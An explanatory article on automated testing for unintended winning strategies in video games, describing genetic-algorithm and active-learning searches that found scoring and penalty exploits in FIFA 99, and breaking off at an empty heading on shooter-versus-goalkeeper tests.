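# Automated search for unintended winning strategies in video games, and the problem of defining intended play

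## What a sweet spot is and how a program can search for one

Many video games can be beaten repeatedly with a simple manoeuvre that their designers never meant to allow. Players are good at finding these manoeuvres. Since 2004, researchers and game studios have tried to find them first, using programs that play a game many times and keep whatever works suspiciously well.

FIFA 99, a football game published by Electronic Arts, has such a manoeuvre at the corner kick. The player aims the kick at one particular spot, at an angle of about 28 degrees, then presses left, then shoot. An attacker controls the ball and steps away from the goalkeeper, the goalkeeper runs out, and the shot goes in. *Dealing with parameterized actions in behavior testing of commercial computer games*, by Denzinger, Loose and colleagues, describes how a search program found this manoeuvre in a little over three minutes.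 It scored every time in their experiments, whereas real footballers score from only some corners. A player who knows the manoeuvre has little reason to try anything else.

### Sweet spots, exploits and glitches

A sweet spot is a situation or manoeuvre that lets a player win over and over with too little effort. Researchers took the term from players. *Machine Learning for Semi-Automated Gameplay Analysis*, by Southey, Holte and colleagues, uses it for manoeuvres in sports games that let a player score repeatedly with unreasonable ease, and uses "hard spot" for situations where scoring is too difficult. A player must be able to repeat the manoeuvre, so Southey and colleagues would probably not worry about a corner kick that scored only when the ball landed on one exact pixel, because no human player could hit that pixel reliably.

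An exploit is any way of gaining an advantage that the designers would not accept if they saw it. They usually have to see an exploit before they can forbid it, because they had not thought of it. Players may view the same trick differently. *Players' Perception of Bugs and Glitches in Video Games* (2025) describes how competitors in the shooter Counter-Strike: Global Offensive used known bugs to win matches and sometimes whole tournaments. Their defenders said they had altered nothing and had only explored everything the game offered, while others called it cheating.

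A glitch is behaviour that comes from an error in the program. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (Forward, Limmer and colleagues, 2024) sorts 237 glitches from four old Super Mario games by the kind of programming mistake behind each. One is the wall jump in Super Mario Bros. (1985). On every frame, the game moves Mario according to his speed without checking whether anything is in the way, then pushes him back if he has ended up inside something solid. When Mario runs into a wall, he is therefore slightly inside it for a moment. Each brick in the wall counts as a separate surface, so if the player presses jump at that moment, the game detects a brick under Mario's foot and lets him jump again. The mistake is that the game handles the jump before it corrects Mario's position.

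Many glitches do no harm. Some are funny, and speedrunners (people who compete to finish a game as fast as possible) value the ones that save them seconds. Outsiders also can't always tell whether something is a glitch. Forward and colleagues worked without the source code and concede that they cannot know whether some of the behaviour was intentional.

An exploit need not involve a glitch. *Using Genetically Optimized Artificial Intelligence to improve Gameplaying Fun for Strategical Games* (Salge, Lipski and colleagues, 2008) describes a clear case in the team's own strategy game, Rise of Atlantis. A player could hire as many troops as possible, set them all to harvesting grain, sell the grain and hire more troops with the money. Prices in the game fall when villagers have more of something than they need, which should have made this unprofitable. But grain normally cost two gold pieces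 and a rule kept every price at one gold piece or more, so grain could never lose more than half its value. The program calculated every price correctly, but the rule was a bad one, and the strategy disappeared when the team changed the minimum price.

Salge and colleagues call this a dominant strategy: a way of playing that is better than the alternatives in every situation, so the player has no real choice. Professional players of the team shooter Overwatch found something close to one. Engadget's *Overwatch League's latest big change is great for viewers* (2019) credits it to a lower-tier team called GOATS, which combined three "tanks" (characters who soak up damage) with three supports, such as healers, to take advantage of one new character's strength at close range. Better teams copied the line-up. According to PC Gamer's *Forced role lock is the dramatic change Overwatch League needed*,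 it remained the dominant strategy for most of the league's second season, until a new rule required every team to have two tanks, two supports and two damage dealers. The solution was again to change the rules, since there was no faulty code to repair. In the first week under the new rule, players used all 30 of the game's characters.

A sweet spot can be overwhelming without being a dominant strategy. The designer David Sirlin gives an example in *Balancing Multiplayer Games, Part 2: Viable Options*. In the fighting game Super Street Fighter 2 Turbo, if the wrestler Honda throws the soldier Guile in the corner, he can follow up with more throws that almost guarantee victory. But Honda has such trouble getting near Guile that the match as a whole still favours Guile. Sirlin thinks a situation like this can be acceptable, but when he rebalanced the game for its HD Remix edition, he removed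 the throw sequence and made it easier for Honda to approach, because he wanted both players to have more decisions to make.

### Why developers go looking

A commercial game has to entertain, which limits how hard it can be. Southey and colleagues write that a game frustrates people if it is too hard and bores them if it is too easy. A sweet spot makes the game more boring because a player who knows it can skip the part that was meant to be difficult. Salge and colleagues add that hiding a game's inner workings only delays this problem. Once players find the winning strategy, they follow it without making any real decisions.

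Chan, Denzinger and colleagues observed in *Evolutionary behavior testing of commercial computer games* (2004) that many companies were reluctant to sell a game whose computer-controlled characters they could not predict. The industry uses the term "game AI" for the part of a game that controls opponents and team-mates, whether or not it learns. A company that could test its game AI more thoroughly could take more risks in designing it.

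Studios traditionally test games by employing people to play them. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues at Electronic Arts say in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) that testing takes a significant part of a game's development budget and staff. Their example is the goalkeeper in the ice hockey game NHL 26. Testers look for unfair ways to beat him in sessions that last hours, and every change to the goalkeeper or the game around him is a reason to start again.

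Human testers also tend to miss strategies that people wouldn't normally play. Salge and colleagues noticed that several of the winning strategies in their game consisted of dull, repeated moves or neglected whole parts of the game, and that human testers usually avoid both. Denzinger and colleagues found an odder case in FIFA 99, where their program won penalties by switching control away from the attacker who had the ball. The game then steered him almost out of the penalty area, and a defender brought him down from behind. Hardly anyone tests this because hardly anyone would think of playing that way.

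Sirlin has a further worry, which is time. It can take players years to work out what is really effective in a competitive game, and the testers who try it before release are at the very start of that process. What looks to them like the best strategy may only be the best one so far. (He still insists that theory cannot replace experts playing to win.)

### Inputs, states and chance

To search for a sweet spot, a program needs a description of play that it can use. Chan and colleagues proposed one that fits nearly any game. The player supplies a series of inputs, or actions, a₁, a₂, …, aₘ, called the action sequence. The corner kick above is a very short one. The game starts in state s₀ and passes through states s₁, s₂, …, sₘ, one after each action. A state is everything the game keeps track of at that moment, including the positions of the ball and players and the score. Doing nothing also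 counts as an action, so a pause is a run of "no input" entries in the sequence.

The tester then adds an unwanted-behaviour test, a yes-or-no condition on the states, such as "the attacking team has scored". The program searches for an action sequence that makes the condition true.

In most games, the next state depends on the current state, the action and a random number, so playing the same action sequence ten times usually produces ten somewhat different series of states. For example, a pass aimed at a team-mate may land a little to one side, where an opponent gets to it first. Because a single goal may be luck, the tester has to run each promising sequence repeatedly and measure how often it scores. A sequence that scores half the time has about a one in a thousand chance of scoring in all ten runs ((½)¹⁰ = 1/1,024).

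Why not try every sequence? Chan and colleagues gave their program twelve actions for FIFA 99: eight directions, pass, shoot, switch to another footballer, and do nothing. With twelve choices at each step there are 12 × 12 = 144 sequences of two steps and 1,728 of three. For twenty steps the number is

12²⁰ ≈ 3.8 × 10²¹.

A computer that could play a million of these sequences every second, far faster than any real football video game can run, would need about 120 million years to play them all. Running each one a hundred times to allow for luck would take 12 billion years. These sequences are only twenty steps long, while a whole match takes tens of thousands of steps, although testers can start from a saved position, such as a kick-off or a corner, and look at one attack at a time.

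Chess programs also face huge numbers of move sequences, and they cope by looking ahead and dropping unpromising lines early. Chan and colleagues argue that this approach does not carry over, because it requires good predictions of where a line leads, and these are nearly impossible to make in these games. Without them, a program has to go through the sequences exhaustively.

### Breeding action sequences

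The first teams used a genetic algorithm instead. It keeps a population of candidates, scores each one with a fitness function, recombines and mutates the better-scoring ones, and discards the worse ones.

A toy example shows the steps. Suppose the pitch is a single row of squares. An attacker with the ball starts four squares from the goal and has four actions to spend. Each can be LEFT (one square nearer, though never closer than one square), RIGHT (one square farther away), WAIT or SHOOT, and a shot scores only from one square away. There are 4⁴ = 256 possible sequences, and exactly one of them scores: LEFT, LEFT, LEFT, SHOOT. For the fitness function, take the attacker's final distance from the goal, with zero for a goal, so that low numbers are good. The algorithm begins with a few random sequences:

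| Candidate | Action sequence | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| A | LEFT, LEFT, WAIT, RIGHT | 3 |
| B | WAIT, RIGHT, LEFT, SHOOT | 4 |
| C | RIGHT, RIGHT, WAIT, SHOOT | 6 |
| D | RIGHT, WAIT, RIGHT, RIGHT | 7 |

The algorithm discards C and D and makes new candidates from A and B. One way is crossover, which cuts both parents at the same point and joins the front of one to the back of the other. The first half of A and the second half of B make LEFT, LEFT, LEFT, SHOOT, which scores a goal. The other way is mutation, which changes one action at random. If the WAIT in A becomes LEFT, the attacker finishes two squares from the goal instead of three, so this new candidate will probably become a parent itself. The algorithm then ranks everything again and repeats the cycle until it finds a suitable candidate or runs out of time.

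This example makes the search look easier than it usually is, because it succeeds in a single generation. Real searches need many generations, and they pick parents partly at random so that a mediocre candidate with one useful feature still has a chance. But the example does show why the fitness function matters so much. A, B, C and D all failed the test for unwanted behaviour, so the algorithm needed the distance to the goal to identify which of them came close. Someone has to design such a measure for each game and each kind of unwanted behaviour, and Chan and colleagues regard this as the crucial part of the method. In a game with random effects, the algorithm also adds up each sequence's fitness over several runs so that a poor sequence isn't selected because of one lucky bounce.

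### Learning from reward

Later teams turned to reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The program picks each action after observing the current state, rather than writing out a list of actions in advance. It then sees what happens and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts it builds a policy, a rule that gives an action for each state it might observe.

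On the same toy pitch, suppose a goal earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and an attempt ends with the first shot. One simple version of the method keeps a table of estimates, one for each pair of square and action, all starting at zero. After each action it moves the estimate for that action halfway towards a target, which is the reward just received plus 0.9 times the best estimate for the square the attacker has reached. The program wanders at first, but eventually it shoots from one square away and scores, which raises the estimate for SHOOT on that square from 0 to 0.5. The next time it steps from the second square to the first, the estimate for LEFT on the second square rises to half of 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225, because the best estimate on the first square is now 0.5. Further attempts raise the estimates for squares farther back in the same way, until the estimates settle at 1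 for the shot and at 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 for the three steps leading up to it. A program that always takes the action with the highest estimate then walks to the goal and shoots.

If something knocks the attacker back a square, the policy still gives an action for the new position, whereas a fixed sequence from a genetic algorithm would carry on and shoot from the wrong place. This helps in a game with many random effects. A real game has far too many states for a table, so neural networks supply the estimates and the policy. In the hockey work of Fuchs and colleagues, the program observes the position, speed and orientation of the puck, the net and the goalkeeper, and its actions are the buttons and sticks of an ordinary controller. It earns reward for goals, with smaller amounts for moving the puck closer and for taking promising shots. Like the distance measure in the toy example, these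 smaller rewards guide the program early in training, when it almost never scores by accident.

### Finding it and recognising it

Neither search method can distinguish a fair goal from an unfair one, since both kinds of goal would earn the same reward on the toy pitch. Any automated search for exploits therefore needs a way to recognise unintended play as well as a way to find it. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, treat these as separate abilities: a skilled player can pass a defect without noticing it, and a reliable checker is of little use in parts of a game that nobody reaches.

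Testers measure coverage, which is how much of a game's possible states or places a test has visited. High coverage is reassuring when a fault would be obvious on arrival, such as a hole in the floor. It is less reassuring for a sweet spot, because each state along the way may look ordinary and the problem is that the same ending follows every time.

For the second problem they need a test oracle, which is a rule, program or person that decides whether an observed behaviour is correct. Some oracles are easy to find, such as the rule that a crash means something is wrong. Programs built on large language models can now check for much more than crashes. Luo and colleagues report that one of them, TITAN, completed its tasks in 95 of 100 runs in two commercial online role-playing games and found four previously unknown bugs. Another, GameGen-Verifier, checks whether a game's mechanics match their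 written description, and it agreed with human experts on about 92 per cent of the checks across 100 small web games. It needs that description, however, and the FIFA 99 corner kick would pass such a check because a ball in the net counts as a goal under the rules of the game.

Fuchs and colleagues say that exploits are hard to define before anyone has seen them, and in their system a person still reviews what the program finds. The earliest work, by Chan and colleagues, used a rough substitute for a definition. Their program treated any goal scored straight from the kick-off, without losing the ball, as unwanted behaviour, even though the aim of the game is to score. People then judged which of the goals looked wrong.

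## FIFA 99: evolving button sequences that always score

Chan and colleagues tested FIFA 99 in 2004, when it was already an old game. Four of the five researchers worked at the University of Calgary, and the fifth, John Buchanan, worked at Electronic Arts. The game was convenient to test because it had an interface through which an outside program could control the footballers. The team extended this interface so that their program could read more of the game's state and feed in action sequences, as a player would with a controller.

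Every attack began from the same kick-off. The program searched for an action sequence that would score nearly every time it was repeated, without the ball going out or reaching the other team. The researchers called this method evolutionary behaviour testing. It uses the genetic algorithm from the toy pitch, with a more careful fitness function and two extra ways of making new candidates.

### Scoring an attack that fails

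Nearly all random button-pressing fails to score, so the fitness function mostly has to rank failures. The program ran each action sequence k times (ten times, in these experiments) and gave every run a number. If the run reached the unwanted state, the number was j, the count of actions it took to get there. Otherwise it was a sum over the whole run,

n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ,

where m is the length of the sequence and nᵢ measures how far the game still was from the unwanted state after action i. The fitness of the sequence is the total of its k numbers, and lower is better.

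The toy example used only the attacker's final distance from the goal. Adding up the measurements from every step favors an attack that gets close early and stays close over one that wanders and happens to finish in a good place. It also records where an attack started to go wrong, which the program uses when it makes new candidates. Finally, it separates failures clearly from successes, because a success receives a penalty of at most m points, while a failure receives the sum of m measurements, most of them far larger than 1.

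For FIFA 99, the team took nᵢ to be the distance between the opponents' goal and the footballer with the ball, multiplied by a penalty for the part of the pitch he was in. There were four zones:

- zone 1, from the opponents' goal to the edge of the penalty box
- zone 2, the third of the pitch nearest that goal
- zone 3, the half of the pitch nearest that goal
- zone 4, the whole pitch

The zones overlap, and the program applied the penalty for the smallest one that contained the footballer. If the attackers had lost the ball, nᵢ was a fixed maximum instead. The team set this maximum higher than any distance multiplied by any penalty, so that losing the ball was worse than having it anywhere on the pitch, even next to one's own goal. (There was one step of grace. The maximum applied only if the attackers had the ball neither after the latest action nor after the one before, which presumably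 allowed for a pass in flight.)

All the numbers in this example are invented. The pitch is 100 metres long, the penalties for zones 1 to 4 are 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, and the maximum is 200. The program runs a sequence of five actions twice. In the first run, the attackers keep the ball and get within 10 metres of the goal but don't score. In the second run, an opponent takes the ball at the third action.

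| After action | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 m × 1.0 = 52 | 52 m × 1.0 = 52 |
| 2 | 40 m × 1.1 = 44 | 40 m × 1.1 = 44 |
| 3 | 30 m × 1.2 = 36 | 40 m × 1.1 = 44 (step of grace) |
| 4 | 20 m × 1.2 = 24 | 200 |
| 5 | 10 m × 1.3 = 13 | 200 |
| Total | 169 | 540 |

The fitness of this sequence is 169 + 540 = 709. If the fifth action of run 1 had been a successful shot, run 1 would add 5 points instead of 169, and the fitness would improve to 545. With a goal on the fifth action of both runs, the fitness would be 10, and with a goal on the third action of both, it would be 6.

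The program favours reliable sequences first, because it penalises one failed run far more than a few extra actions. Among sequences that always score, it favours those that score sooner. The team wanted short sequences because a developer can more easily work out why they succeed.

Chan and colleagues chose to make the penalties highest close to the goal. Equal penalties, or penalties that rise with distance, would have driven the search straight towards the goal. With slightly higher penalties in the nearer zones, an attacker gains less by hurrying. In the example's invented numbers, a footballer 34 metres out has a penalty of 34 × 1.1 = 37.4 points, which rises to 32 × 1.2 = 38.4 if he moves up to 32 metres and enters zone 2. The researchers hoped that attacks which held back for a while would catch the opponents off guard.

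The general scheme does not depend on football. A tester could use it to look for a particular way of losing, or for an error state that programmers use during development and no player should reach.

### Changing the action before the mistake

The algorithm's two operators, ordinary crossover and mutation, work here as they did on the toy pitch. The program stores actions as numbers, which wrap around when the game accepts only some actions. If only four actions are available, for example, 9 means the same as 1. Any sequence of numbers, including one produced by crossover or mutation, is therefore a legal way to play.

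Mutation and crossover both waste a lot of effort on long sequences. If a sequence of 20 actions loses the ball at the ninth, a random mutation has an 11 in 20 chance of falling after that point, where it can at best help win the ball back. Crossover can attach the second half of a sequence to a different first half. That second half evolved to suit the position its original first half led to, so the same buttons may now send the wrong footballer in a useless direction.

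Chan and colleagues therefore added targeted versions of both operators, which keep the part of an attack that worked and change it where it broke down. During each run, the program notes the first action at which the nearness measure gets much worse. For FIFA 99, the team counted only losing the ball as much worse. If a sequence loses the ball at action 14 in one run and at action 9 in another, the program uses action 9. Targeted crossover then keeps the first eight actions and takes the rest from the other parent. Targeted mutation replaces the eighth action.

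The program used the targeted operators four times as often as the ordinary ones. It still needed some ordinary ones, because targeting raises the risk that the whole population settles too early on one mediocre line of attack. The team report that early experiments without targeting were not very successful, but they published no side-by-side comparison for FIFA 99 and say that the effect of targeting needs more analysis.

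They do point to an earlier comparison in a simpler game. Denzinger and Ennis, in *Improving Evolutionary Learning of Cooperative Behavior by Including Accountability of Strategy Components*, evolved strategies for hunters chasing prey across a grid. Their fitness function had the same form. It was the number of steps if the hunters caught the prey, and otherwise the sum of the distances over the whole chase. Each strategy was a set of rules, and the new version of the program counted how often each rule had brought the hunters closer. When it combined two strategies, it favoured the rules with good records but left some of the choice to chance.

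This usually helped a great deal. In one game, a hunter had to learn to support a partner who always headed straight for the prey. Learning time fell from about 20 minutes to 9, the average chase shortened from 73 steps to 30, and the share of successful runs rose from 60 to 85 per cent. In a maze, though, the new version did worse than the old one, because a hunter there often has to move away from the prey to reach it, and the program recorded every such move as a mistake.

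Football has a similar problem, since a pass backwards can open up an attack. The targeted operators for FIFA 99 avoided at least part of it because they ignored distance and reacted only when the ball was lost.

### Ten goals in ten runs

At first the team accepted any sequence that scored in all ten of its runs, and every series of experiments produced at least one. But when they watched some of these sequences at normal speed, the sequences did not score. So they added a second stage, in which the program ran each candidate another 100 times and kept it only if at least 80 of those ended in a goal.

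Ten out of ten sounds like strong evidence, and for a single sequence chosen in advance it would be. A sequence that really scores 70 per cent of the time will score ten times in a row with a probability of

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028,

or about 3 per cent. But a genetic algorithm tries a huge number of sequences and breeds from the ones that appear to do well, including the lucky ones. Imagine a search that comes across 10,000 different sequences with a true scoring rate of 70 per cent. About 280 of them would pass the first stage. Only about five would pass both.

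The table gives the chance of passing each stage for several true scoring rates, if every run is independent of the others.

| True scoring rate | Scores in 10 of 10 runs | Scores in at least 80 of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | less than one in a billion |
| 70% | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 10.7% | 56% |
| 90% | 34.9% | 99.9% |

The second stage separates good sequences from middling ones much better than the first. It also added little computation, since the program did the extra runs only for the few sequences that had passed the first stage. However, requiring ten out of ten can reject serious sweet spots. A sequence that scores nine times in ten, as in the 90 per cent row, fails the first stage about 65 per cent of the time. That is acceptable for a developer who wants a few examples to fix, but the number of surviving sequences can't be used as a count of all the sweet spots in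 the game.

The runs were not fully independent either. The team found that FIFA 99's random number generator was not very random when a program called it many times in quick succession. Ten runs in a row could therefore partly repeat one another, and a sequence might score in all ten because of a single piece of luck. To reduce this problem, the program left short delays between the 100 extra runs.

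About 100 sequences passed both stages.

### Goals that look fine once

One series of experiments produced three related attacks. All three begin with the same passing, which leaves an attacker with the ball and only one defender and the goalkeeper to beat. In the first attack, he dribbles up to the goalkeeper, who fouls him, but the ball is already moving fast enough to roll into the goal. The program then evolved a second ending from the first, in which the attacker feints so the goalkeeper cannot foul him, then walks into the goal with the ball. This is a little risky because the defender is still close by. In the third ending, he deceives the goalkeeper again and immediately kicks the ball into the empty net, before the defender can catch him.

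These three goals show much of how the search progressed. The program kept an opening that worked, and all the improvement came in the last few actions.

In the other, odder attack, a winger (an attacker who plays near the side of the pitch) kicks the ball towards the goal line, close to the corner, and races a defender for it. The ball seems to be going out. The defender evidently expects this and slows down, but the ball is slowing down too. The winger catches up with the defender and the ball, passes it into the middle just before it crosses the line, and an unmarked team-mate scores.

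Chan and colleagues say that it would be realistic, and amusing, if a defender misjudged the ball like this once in a game. In FIFA 99 he makes the same mistake nearly every time, however often the winger has fooled him before. The goalkeeper's foul could also happen in real football, but not in attack after attack. A tester who saw either goal once would have had no reason to report it.

Repetition therefore makes these goals suspicious, and a program can measure it. The team's test for unwanted behaviour was much cruder. They state that they used scoring as a stand-in, to show what the method could do. They considered many of the sequences acceptable because the football looked realistic and a person would have found them hard enough to repeat. Others looked unrealistic, and the team thought Electronic Arts should change the game AI to deal with them. They don't say how many of the 100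 sequences fell into each group.

They also withheld some results because, although FIFA 99 was old, they did not want to reveal too many of the behaviours that its designers considered unwanted. Neither they nor the designers saw the published attacks as big problems, although such attacks could spoil the game for very good players. This makes the study hard for outsiders to judge, because its best evidence would be the results it leaves out.

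In all the sequences, the attackers play around midfield for some time before anyone makes a long pass forward. Chan and colleagues note that the opponents had plenty of chances to take the ball during these long build-ups but very seldom did. They suggest making interceptions more likely, which would weaken all of these attacks. But the zone penalties rewarded attackers for holding back, so the fitness function may partly explain why every attack has this slow build-up. A search with different penalties might have found quick attacks that need a different fix.

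### Aiming a corner kick

The kick-off experiments left out some of the game's actions. To take a corner, a player has to choose where to aim as well as press a button, and a list of twelve simple actions cannot represent that choice. In 2005, Denzinger and colleagues described a corner by two coordinates on the pitch and an angle of up to 90 degrees, and let the program evolve these three numbers along with the button presses that followed.

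They could have put the three numbers into the action sequence and mutated them with the rest. They decided against it because a good aim might be discarded along with a bad set of buttons, and the program would be unable to measure the quality of the aim separately. They also expected the targeted operators to keep attributing failures to the corner early in the search, when all the aims were still poor. The program would also have to search every combination of aim and buttons at once.

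The program kept two populations, one of 20 aims and one of 10 action sequences. In every generation it tried each action sequence with each aim, which took 200 corner kicks. An action sequence's fitness was its total over the 20 aims, which favoured sequences that worked with several of them. Similarly, an aim did well if it worked with several action sequences. The program then bred a new generation of both populations, mutating the aims by adding or subtracting a small random amount.

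The fitness of an aim had two parts: the state of the game immediately after the kick, with a weight of 20, and the result of the whole attack, with a weight of 1. With the invented numbers from the kick-off example, the first part for each action sequence is 20 × 13 = 260 if the corner reaches an attacker 10 metres from the goal, and 20 × 200 = 4,000 if it goes to an opponent. Nothing that happens afterwards can make up that difference, so the rest of the attack matters much only if the corner reaches a team-mate.

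The test for unwanted behaviour was now true for a goal or a penalty. The program tried each pair of aim and buttons only once per generation, so a single success flagged it. The second stage did nearly all the filtering by running each flagged pair another 100 times and requiring at least 80 successes.

Every run of the search produced at least one pair that passed and scored a goal. These were the three shortest, all of which scored every time in the experiments:

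| Buttons after the corner | Search time |
|---|---|
| left, shoot | 3 min 15 s |
| down-right, up, shoot | 3 min 13 s |
| left, down, down-right, shoot | 7 min 22 s |

The first two came from the same run and use exactly the same aim. The program found the three-button version first and the two-button version two seconds later, which reflects its preference for short sequences. The third came from a different run and has a slightly different aim.

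Denzinger and colleagues cite an old football saying that a corner is half a goal, which they say is no longer true of professional football but is definitely true of FIFA 99. As with the kick-off, they thought many of the goals looked acceptable, apart from how often the game allowed them.

### Penalties nobody was looking for

From corners, the program found more sequences that won a penalty than sequences that scored a goal. The penalty sequences were longer, but the program found them earlier in the search. The team had included penalties in the test with the kick-off in mind and had not expected many from corners.

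In the paper's example, the program wins a penalty when a defender fouls an attacker whom the game AI has steered almost out of the penalty box. After the corner, the program performs ten actions, two of which switch control to another footballer. It makes the first switch while the attacker is still trying to get the ball under control, and the second just as the defender brings him down. Several other sequences also won a penalty by handing the most important attacker over to the game AI.

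The foul is better evidence for the method than the goals are. A defender has no reason to foul an attacker who is leaving the box, so it is much easier to argue that the result is a fault. Denzinger and colleagues call it a weakness in the game AI that the developers should have avoided. They think a developer would want to remove it or let a player get away with it only once or twice. The second remedy would keep the foul as a mistake that defenders sometimes make, but stop players from exploiting it repeatedly.

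The penalties also show that the results depend on how the test defines unwanted behaviour. If the test had covered only goals, the program would have treated each of these fouls as a failed attack. Denzinger and colleagues planned to write tests unrelated to scoring. Newer FIFA games had star players, modelled on real footballers, with special moves and abilities that the designers wanted to work in specific ways. Human testers struggled to create the situations needed to check this. A search program could reach such a situation in many different ways and let a person watch what happened.

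Denzinger's later work moved to strategy games, in which the program has to control a group of units at once. Atalla and Denzinger (2009), in *Improving Testing of Multi-Unit Computer Players for Unwanted Behavior using Coordination Macros*, added ready-made group manoeuvres to the list of actions. Blackadar and Denzinger (2011), in *Behavior Learning-Based Testing of Starcraft Competition Entries*, applied the method to programs that play StarCraft. In the 2011 paper, human testers still decide whether a weakness in a game made for people needs fixing.

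Chan and colleagues also hoped that better testing would make studios less nervous about using machine learning in the games themselves. Electronic Arts announced in March 2026 that EA Sports FC 26, a later game in the same football series, uses reinforcement learning to make its goalkeepers behave more like human goalkeepers.

### Could a player do it?

A sweet spot matters only if people can use it, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a person would find it rather difficult to repeat their kick-off sequences with good enough timing. The program pressed every button at exactly the right moment in all of the 100 extra runs, so those runs show that a sequence works despite the game's own randomness, but not that it tolerates small timing errors by a player. The team could have tested this by shifting some of the presses slightly and counting the goals again, but they left human reaction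 time for future work.

Xiao (2007), a member of a University of Alberta group that was also testing FIFA 99, makes the same criticism in *Applying Machine Learning and Selective Sampling Techniques to Game Software Testing*. Xiao calls the Calgary program the Cheat Finding System and writes that some of its sequences might be too complex for a human player to reproduce.

That is fair to the long kick-off sequences, but much less so to a corner followed by two button presses. Xiao's own account suggests that people could do something similar. Many FIFA 99 players already exploited corners, and attackers almost always scored from some of them. According to Xiao, a fixed sequence works so well there because every footballer starts each corner in the same place, as long as the teams and settings are the same. A player who has found a good aim can therefore reuse it without adjusting anything.

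Unlike the kick-off experiments, the corner experiments have some support from real play, but players had found this kind of weakness before the program did. Nobody ran the search on an unreleased game, where it might have found weaknesses before players could. The search's speed is still encouraging, because it takes only a few minutes and a studio could repeat it after every change to the game.

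Xiao's other criticism is that game companies prefer a general summary of how their game behaves to a collection of individual action sequences. A developer who receives 100 scoring sequences has to watch each one and work out what went wrong, and several may have the same cause, as the three endings above suggest. If the developer then changes the goalkeeper so that one sequence stops working, a corner aimed a metre to the left may still score. The Alberta group's alternative, described in *Semi-Automated Gameplay Analysis by Machine Learning* (Southey, Xiao and colleagues, 2005), was to map whole areas of the pitch where goals come too easily.

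## FIFA 99 again: mapping where goals are too easy

In 2004 and 2005 a group at the University of Alberta also tested FIFA 99, again with John Buchanan of Electronic Arts. Their program, SAGA-ML (semi-automated gameplay analysis by machine learning), plays one situation thousands of times from different starting points and summarises the results as rules about where it is easy to score. A second program, SoccerViz, draws the rules on a picture of the pitch. Electronic Arts supplied the source code of its FIFA 99 testbed, which had the full game AI and physics but only simple graphics.

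The team wanted to find hard spots, where good players can't score, as well as sweet spots, where anyone can. The evolutionary search from Calgary could never find hard spots because it discards attacks that fail to score. SAGA-ML keeps the failures, so its map shows both kinds of area.

### From samples to rules

Xiao, Southey and colleagues (2005), in *Software Testing by Active Learning for Commercial Games*, treat the game as a black box. The program chooses what goes in, records what comes out and learns a model of the connection. It works in a loop:

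1. Play a batch of randomly chosen situations and record the results.
2. Learn a set of if-then rules that predict those results.
3. Stop if the rules are the same as last time, or if time has run out.
4. Otherwise, use the rules to choose new situations, play them, add the results to the old ones and go back to step 2.

This is a form of active learning, in which a learning program picks its own examples. The first batch is random because a regular grid can miss bugs. Southey and colleagues point out that a program that tried every fourth pixel across the pitch would never find a bug that occurs only at odd-numbered pixels.

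The rules come from C4.5, a standard program that learns a series of yes-or-no questions, each comparing one number with a threshold. *Semi-Automated Gameplay Analysis* (Southey and Holte, 2005) gives an example of a rule it might produce. The rule predicts that 70 per cent of shots will go in when they are taken less than 5 metres from the goalkeeper, at an angle of 30 to 40 degrees to him, while he stands within a metre of the middle of his goal.

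When only two numbers describe a situation, each rule is a rectangle on the pitch. The program merges overlapping rectangles that make the same prediction into one region, then places new samples on both sides of the region's outer edge. Suppose a ball landing 8 metres from the goal line led to a goal, one landing at 12 metres did not, and the first rule puts the edge at 10. The program then tries 9.5 and 10.5. If both score, the edge was too close to the goal, and the next set of rules will move it farther away. Samples along the inner borders, where merged rectangles meet, would be wasted because the prediction is the same on both sides.

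FIFA 99 is partly random, so the program plays each situation ten times. In his thesis experiments, Xiao labelled a situation "score" if at least four of the ten runs ended in a goal. A single label is not very reliable. A situation with a true scoring rate of 30 per cent has a 35 per cent chance of getting the label, and one with a true rate of 60 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of not getting it. But a rule usually covers many neighbouring situations, so the errors partly cancel out.

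### Why distance and angle work better

SAGA-ML connects to the game through an abstraction layer, a piece of code written for that particular game. The layer passes three lists of numbers between them: the starting state, the player's actions and the result the designer wants to measure. To use SAGA-ML on another game, a studio would mainly have to write a new layer.

The layer also translates. FIFA 99 stores each footballer's position as x and y coordinates, but the result of a shot depends on the distance and angle between the shooter and the goalkeeper, and on where the shooter is in relation to the goalposts. If the learner receives the distance d, "within 5 metres of the goalkeeper" is a single comparison, d ≤ 5. In coordinates, the same condition is

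(xₛ − x₉)² + (yₛ − y₉)² ≤ 25,

where (xₛ, yₛ) is the shooter's position and (x₉, y₉) the goalkeeper's. C4.5 can't write this as a rule, because it compares only one number at a time. It has to approximate the condition with boxes, such as "shooter's x between 10 and 12, goalkeeper's x between 11 and 14", and it needs new boxes whenever the two men stand somewhere else. Each box requires its own samples, and the designer gets a long list of rules instead of one. Southey and Holte report that distances and angles did lead to better rules.

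Someone has to choose these measurements by hand, and the choice limits what the map can show. If FIFA 99 had a bug at odd-numbered pixels, it would look like random noise after the layer converted the positions to distances and angles. The Alberta team also had to explore a lot of unfamiliar code to build the layer. They expected this to be much easier for the game's programmers, who already know which numbers matter.

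### The corner kick

The footballers' starting positions at a corner are fixed, so the search varies only the two numbers that set where the ball lands. Xiao changed the game so that the kick always came from the same corner and the first attacker to touch the ball had to shoot immediately. He also switched off the video clips that normally play when the ball goes out.

Xiao started with 100 landing points and added 30 in each of 100 rounds, for a total of 3,100. Each point was run ten times, which makes 31,000 corners. He estimates that a human tester needs at least ten seconds just to get the game into a corner kick. At that rate, setting them all up would take about 86 hours.

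The map showed a large region around the goalpost nearer the kicker. According to Southey and colleagues, a player who kicks the ball into this region has a better than 40 per cent chance of scoring. They replayed some of the samples to find out why and saw a nearby defender run away from the ball instead of intercepting it.

This corner scores 40 per cent of the time, while the Calgary sequences all scored at least 80 times in 100. The Calgary search would almost certainly have rejected it, since the chance of scoring ten times in a row is only 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. But the corner is far easier to use, because the player only has to hit a large area and then shoot at the first touch. It is also a good candidate for repair, because the defender runs away from the ball, which is hard to justify as realistic football.

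### Shooter against goalkeeper

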